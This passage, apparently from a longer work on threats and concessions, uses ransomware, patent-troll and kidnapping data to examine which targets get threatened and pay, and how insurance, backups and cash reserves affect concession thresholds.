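No dataset records whether a target already has all it wants, and companies and governments can nearly always use more money. But some of them resemble a satiable agent in one respect, because they have insurance that may refund what they pay, more cash than they currently need, or backups that can undo most of the damage. Records of ransomware, patent suits and kidnappings show what happens to such targets.

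Ransom, insurance and lawsuit records provide evidence about whom threateners choose, which targets pay, and how much they pay. A factor that affects one often has no visible effect on the others.

### When an insurer refunds the ransom

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them. A victim whose insurer will refund the ransom loses little by paying, like a bank teller who hands over the bank's money. But an insured company is only partly like a satiated agent, because it still wants more money and its insurer may have a say in whether it pays.

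In *Ransomware Economics*, Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues studied attacks on organizations between 2019 and the start of 2023, using reports to the Dutch police and records from a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Of 430 victims, 121 paid. The average payment was €431,000 but the median was €35,000, so a few very large payments dominate the averages in the table.

| Victims | Number | Share that paid | Average payment |
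|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 75 | 44% | €708,000 |
| Uninsured | 307 | 24% | €133,000 |
| No backups | 104 | 27% | €51,000 |
| Backups, but none recoverable | 78 | 58% | €361,000 |
| Partly recoverable backups | 87 | 28% | €488,000 |
| Fully recoverable backups | 122 | 11% | €1.5 million |
| No confirmed data theft | 332 | 25% | €89,000 |
| Confirmed data theft | 88 | 40% | €1.2 million |

Insured victims paid nearly twice as often as uninsured ones. But the two groups differed in other ways, so Meurs and colleagues fitted a two-step model to 382 of the attacks, estimating first what affects whether a victim pays and then what affects how much it pays. They controlled for revenue, backups, data theft, the year, and whether the victim had used the response company. With these controls, insurance had no clear effect on whether victims paid, but among those that did, insured victims paid about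 2.8 times as much as uninsured ones.

The model may understate the effect of insurance on whether victims pay. An insurer may hire a response company for its client, and about half of the victims that used one paid, compared with 21% of those that went only to the police. If such companies make paying easier, the model would attribute part of insurance's effect to them. On the other hand, some victims may turn to a response company only when they are already desperate enough to pay.

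It's also possible that insurance really has no effect on this choice. A policy may cover the damage from an attack as well as the ransom. If it refunds a share r of the ransom d and a share k of the damage h, the concession threshold for a victim that values every euro equally is

(1 − r)d / [(1 − k)h].

When the two shares are equal, they cancel, and the threshold is d/h, as it would be without insurance. A policy that refunded 90% of the ransom but only 50% of the damage would cut the threshold to a fifth of d/h. Meurs and colleagues recorded whether victims had ransomware insurance, but not how much of each loss it covered.

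Equal cover wouldn't explain the larger payments, because it also leaves the most that a victim would pay unchanged. Meurs and colleagues suggest that victims may be willing to pay more when the money is someone else's. Attackers may also demand more from insured victims. According to Computer Weekly, Meurs said that criminals often search a victim's network for its insurance policy and set their demands accordingly. The study measured what victims paid but not what the gangs first demanded, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes.

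A company's revenue is another rough guide to how much a payment hurts. Meurs and colleagues report that payments rose by only 0.12% for each extra 1% of revenue, although the coefficient in their results could imply as much as 0.39%. Either way, larger companies gave up a smaller share of their revenue, yet revenue had no clear effect on whether victims paid. If a low cost relative to revenue were enough to make a victim give in, larger companies should have paid more often, unless they were also better at recovering from attacks.

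Whether victims pay a ransom may depend more on how desperate they are than on how easily they can afford it. Meurs and colleagues cite interviews with 41 British victims, eight of which paid. Those eight had very little to spare and paid mainly to avoid bankruptcy.

### Spare cash and patent suits

Patent-assertion firms, which critics call patent trolls, make no products. They acquire patents and earn money by suing companies that use the inventions or charging them for permission. Defending a suit is expensive, so a company may settle even if it did nothing wrong.

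In *Patent Trolls*, Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2019) examined which companies patent trolls sue. They matched suits from 2005 to 2015 with the accounts of publicly traded companies, giving 50,965 observations, each covering one company in one year. They mainly compared each company's richer years with its poorer ones, adjusting for size, market value, research spending, patents and recent share returns.

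In an average year, patent-assertion firms and individual inventors sued 8.6% of the companies. Adding one standard deviation of cash to an average company's holdings raised its chance of a suit by 7.4 percentage points, to 16%. A jump in cash over the previous year that was in the top 5% for the industry added another 1.7 points.

The average company held $579 million in cash and the standard deviation was about $4.3 billion, so a one-standard-deviation increase means comparing the average company with one that has over eight times as much cash. For an increase from $10 million to $167 million, which spans the middle half of companies, the same calculation gives less than one percentage point. (Cohen and colleagues put this at more than 14 points, apparently because they left out the coefficient.) The strong effect therefore concerns companies with very large reserves.

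Companies were also more likely to be sued when they made more money from businesses unrelated to the patent. For example, higher profits from lumber could make a company more likely to be sued over its software. Among companies with several lines of business, one standard deviation more profit in an unrelated line raised the yearly chance of a suit by 0.58 percentage points, from an average of 3.18%. The same increase in the line that might have used the invention raised it by 0.71 percentage points.

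By contrast, patent suits by companies that sell their own products weren't related to how much cash the target had, and neither were suits over contracts, securities, pollution, employment or injuries. Retaliation may be part of the reason, since a manufacturer that sues another risks a countersuit, whereas a patent-assertion firm sells nothing that the target could sue over. But cash also had no significant effect on suits by individual inventors, who often have no products the target could sue over either.

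Patent-assertion firms also looked for companies that would struggle to resist. They were about 19% more likely to sue a company already busy with other lawsuits, and more likely to sue one with a small legal team. Such a company loses more by fighting, which lowers its concession threshold regardless of how much it values extra money.

Cash clearly attracts this kind of threat, but it is only a rough proxy for a surplus. Companies that settled with patent-assertion firms or lost to them in court cut their research spending by about 20% compared with similar companies. Fear of further suits may explain some of the cut, but a company that had no use for its extra cash could have paid out of that cash and kept its research spending the same. The results on cash also cover only whom the firms sue, not whether companies with more cash settle sooner or for larger sums.

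### Backups and what they can't undo

A company with backups can repair the damage from ransomware cheaply, because it can restore its files without the criminals' key. Backups are the best evidence for the view that some targets have little a threatener can take, although a company that has them need not be satiable.

Of the Dutch victims with fully recoverable backups, 11% paid, compared with 27% of those with no backups. The difference is much larger in Meurs and colleagues' model, where fully recoverable backups cut the odds of paying by a factor of about 27 and partly recoverable ones cut them by more than half. Among victims that paid, backups had no clear effect on the amount.

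Victims whose backups turned out to be useless were the most likely to pay, at 58%. Meurs and colleagues think that companies with valuable data are more likely to keep backups, so these victims may have had more to lose than those that kept none. Attackers also look for backups and delete them, so a guarantee of repair protects an agent only if the threatener can't destroy the guarantee too.

Even a perfect backup doesn't protect victims whose files have been copied, because restoring the files doesn't make them secret again. In the model, data theft had no clear effect on whether victims paid, but it made payments about 4.4 times larger. Something similar seems to have happened in the second quarter of 2026. Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* (2026), based on cases handled by its subsidiary Coveware, reports that the share of victims paying fell to a record low, but the average payment rose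 176% to $1.9 million, partly because a few victims paid very large sums over stolen data.

Victims who pay for secrecy also may not get it. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) describes a June 2026 attack on the company Klue, in which a group called Icarus stole millions of records about Klue's customers. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted. Another criminal group later turned out to have kept samples and the victims' names, so the threats could continue.

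Experience may already have made victims less willing to pay to keep stolen data from being published. The gang CL0P specializes in stealing data from many organizations at once through a flaw in software they all use. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021. Many victims couldn't tell what the gang had taken and saw payment as a practical way to end the matter. By the fifth, in late 2025, Coveware thought the tactic was becoming less effective.

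It is harder to tell whether backups also prevent attacks. According to Digital Government's *Most Ransomware Victims Had No Backup in Place* (2024), most victims in a 2023 survey of larger Dutch organizations had no backup. But the survey covered only victims, so it can't show whether organizations that escaped attack had backups more often, which would suggest that backups offer protection. Attackers also usually can't see a company's backups until they have broken in, so backups are more likely to affect whether a company pays than whether it is attacked.

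Owning less seems to make a company a less attractive target, though the evidence is weak. Meurs's doctoral research, as summarized by the University of Twente, found that Dutch companies with more than 250 employees face a 1.3% risk of a direct attack each year and pay the largest ransoms. Companies with fewer than 50 employees report fewer attacks, but this is partly because they often don't report them.

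Modest wealth offers less protection when attacks are cheap. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) distinguishes expensive attacks aimed at particular large companies from cheap bulk attacks on medium-sized companies. The bulk attackers generally demand less, but more of their victims pay. Alice's $10 demand could become profitable in the same way if her button cost almost nothing to press and she had thousands of people to threaten.

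A target may also attract threats because of what other people have entrusted to it. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners at law firms that several gangs are targeting them personally. The gangs read the partners' profiles on their firms' websites, then call or email them with a convincing story. A partner with simple tastes and little money would still be worth deceiving if their laptop held clients' secrets.

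### Whether concessions bring more kidnappings

A ransom is tiny compared with a rich government's budget, so kidnappings provide some evidence about targets that can easily afford to pay. However, losing the money isn't the main harm to a government. The ransom may finance further attacks, and kidnappers often demand the release of prisoners instead of money.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested whether terrorists' past successes in negotiations led to more kidnappings. Their statistical model allows the underlying rate of kidnapping to change at dates estimated from the data. For 2001 to 2013, they found that successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. For 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

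If refusing would have prevented those extra kidnappings, the total would have fallen to between 53% and 61% of its level in the later period. This is an estimate of b/a, the share of threats that remains after a switch to refusing. In the usual example, with a 50% chance of punishment, an agent that values every unit equally refuses only if that share is below a fifth, and the quadratic agent at its satiation point refuses only if it is below a fiftieth. Neither agent would therefore refuse at the estimated share.

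Deterrence would matter if the threat were less believable. At a b/a of 53%, the agent that values every unit equally should refuse when the chance of punishment is below about 19%. If refusing deterred nobody, that threshold would be 10%. For the quadratic agent, deterrence raises the threshold from 1% to about 1.9%.

However, the countries in the study didn't switch between always paying and never paying. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports that between 2001 and 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 11% of cases involving Americans, 10% of those involving Britons, and 24% of those involving citizens of ten countries with a reputation for conceding, including France, Germany and Italy. A country that paid every time might attract many more kidnappings than these figures suggest.

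Other researchers have found no sign that kidnappers prefer citizens of countries that pay. Jenkins describes a 2015 study in which Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found no noticeable increase in kidnappings of French citizens, although the press often accused France of paying. They concluded that terrorists mostly take whoever is within reach, and that nationality affects what happens to hostages afterwards. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* also found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Americans were the most frequent victims after 2001, with 225 hostages.

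These counts don't show that refusing concessions fails to deter kidnappers. There may be more Americans than Germans in dangerous places, and kidnappers may have other reasons to want them, such as publicity. Brandt and colleagues deal with this better by following each group of countries over time. But a terrorist group that grows stronger may take more hostages and win more concessions, even if the concessions don't cause the kidnappings. Jenkins points out that some al Qaeda kidnappers operated in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. Concessions plausibly encourage some kidnappings, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

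The harm to hostages from refusing to pay is easier to see. According to New America, jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union, compared with 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Loertscher and Milton found that such groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. Jenkins thinks the refusal to pay is only part of the reason, because these groups were also especially hostile to the United States.

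### Growing demands and the kidnapper's risk

Some targets that gave in easily did face larger demands later. In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, and the government released 15 prisoners to free him. It released 40 for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 after guerrillas kidnapped the Swiss ambassador that December.

The Argentine government refused to negotiate, so guerrillas turned to companies, which could easily afford to pay. According to Jenkins, ransom demands soon rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A refusal policy may move threats from a target that refuses to one that pays. This benefits the first target but makes the total number of threats a poor measure of how well its policy works.

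Both waves of kidnapping ended when the governments crushed the guerrilla groups, often by brutal means. Jenkins thinks that what happens to the kidnappers has the most influence on whether kidnappings continue. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms, for example, but ordinary criminals there rarely kidnap people because they are likely to go to prison for it. A target's willingness to pay is therefore much more dangerous where threateners are unlikely to be punished.

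### Insurers that will pay again

Kidnap insurance makes it cheap for a family or company to pay a ransom. In a law-journal comment, Clendenin argues that insurers profit from this trade and leave the American policy of refusing concessions "toothless". A journalist whom Clendenin quotes describes a stable arrangement in which kidnappers, victims and insurers had "found a level at which they are all prepared to work", although insurance might be expected to make ransoms soar.

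Insurers have a reason to keep that level low, because they expect to pay more ransoms and a generous settlement may raise the price for all their clients. A family hopes to pay only once. According to Jenkins, each kidnap insurer had its own team of response specialists by the 1990s. Jenkins worked for one that handled a new kidnapping every two weeks on average. With that much practice, specialists can judge whether a demand is unusual, which a frightened family can't do.

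Kidnap insurance in effect takes the decision about how much to pay away from the person who hardly minds paying. A satiable agent might get similar protection by giving control of its payments to someone who minds the expense more. Private companies hold most of the records, so it is hard to establish how much kidnap insurers save.

Insurance doesn't guarantee this restraint. Insured ransomware victims in the Netherlands paid more than uninsured ones, and Meurs and colleagues note that paying is often an insurer's cheapest option in the short term. An insurer that considers each claim separately has no more reason to hold out than its client does.

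### Fewer payments and more attacks

Ransomware victims have become much less willing to pay. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, found that the share paying fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025 (Computing, *Ransomware payments at record low*). Coveware put the share at 23% in the third quarter of 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*). Among clients of the security company GuidePoint, the share fell from 50% in the third quarter of 2025 to just under 21% a year later (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). The later figure is based on only 29 negotiations, so about six clients paid.

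Coveware attributed the 2025 decline partly to large companies refusing to pay more often. A given ransom is a smaller loss to them than to smaller victims, so the cost of paying does not easily explain their refusals on its own. They may be better prepared to recover, or more concerned about encouraging further attacks.

Comparing the average ransom with the average recovery cost can also make paying look cheaper than it is. Among GuidePoint's clients that paid, the average ransom was $321,000, while Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom. A company that pays still has to clean its systems and restore its files, so only the part of the recovery cost that paying would save belongs in the formula for the concession threshold.

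These refusals haven't reduced the number of attacks. Attackers claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports 2,830 victims in the third quarter of 2026, a record. The attackers' claims may exaggerate the rise, because gangs have more reason to name victims that refuse to pay than those that pay.

Gangs can profit despite many refusals if a few victims pay enough. The median payment in Chainalysis's data rose 368% in 2025, to nearly $60,000, while total ransomware revenue hardly changed. Meurs and colleagues estimate that about 35% of victims would pay €100,000. A gang that demanded this from everyone would collect an average of €35,000 per victim. It would collect the same amount by demanding €1 million if 3.5% paid. If an attack costs $20,000 and a successful one brings in $321,000, the gang breaks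 even when one victim in 16 pays.

One company's refusal to pay also does little to protect it from gangs that attack in bulk. These gangs don't know in advance which victims will pay, so a company with a firm refusal policy may receive almost as many threats as one without. Nearly all the benefit of its refusal goes to other potential victims, so a company that hardly minds paying would have little reason of its own to refuse these gangs. It would have more reason to refuse a gang that studies its targets individually, as those pursuing law-firm partners do, if that gang could find out how the company had responded to earlier threats.
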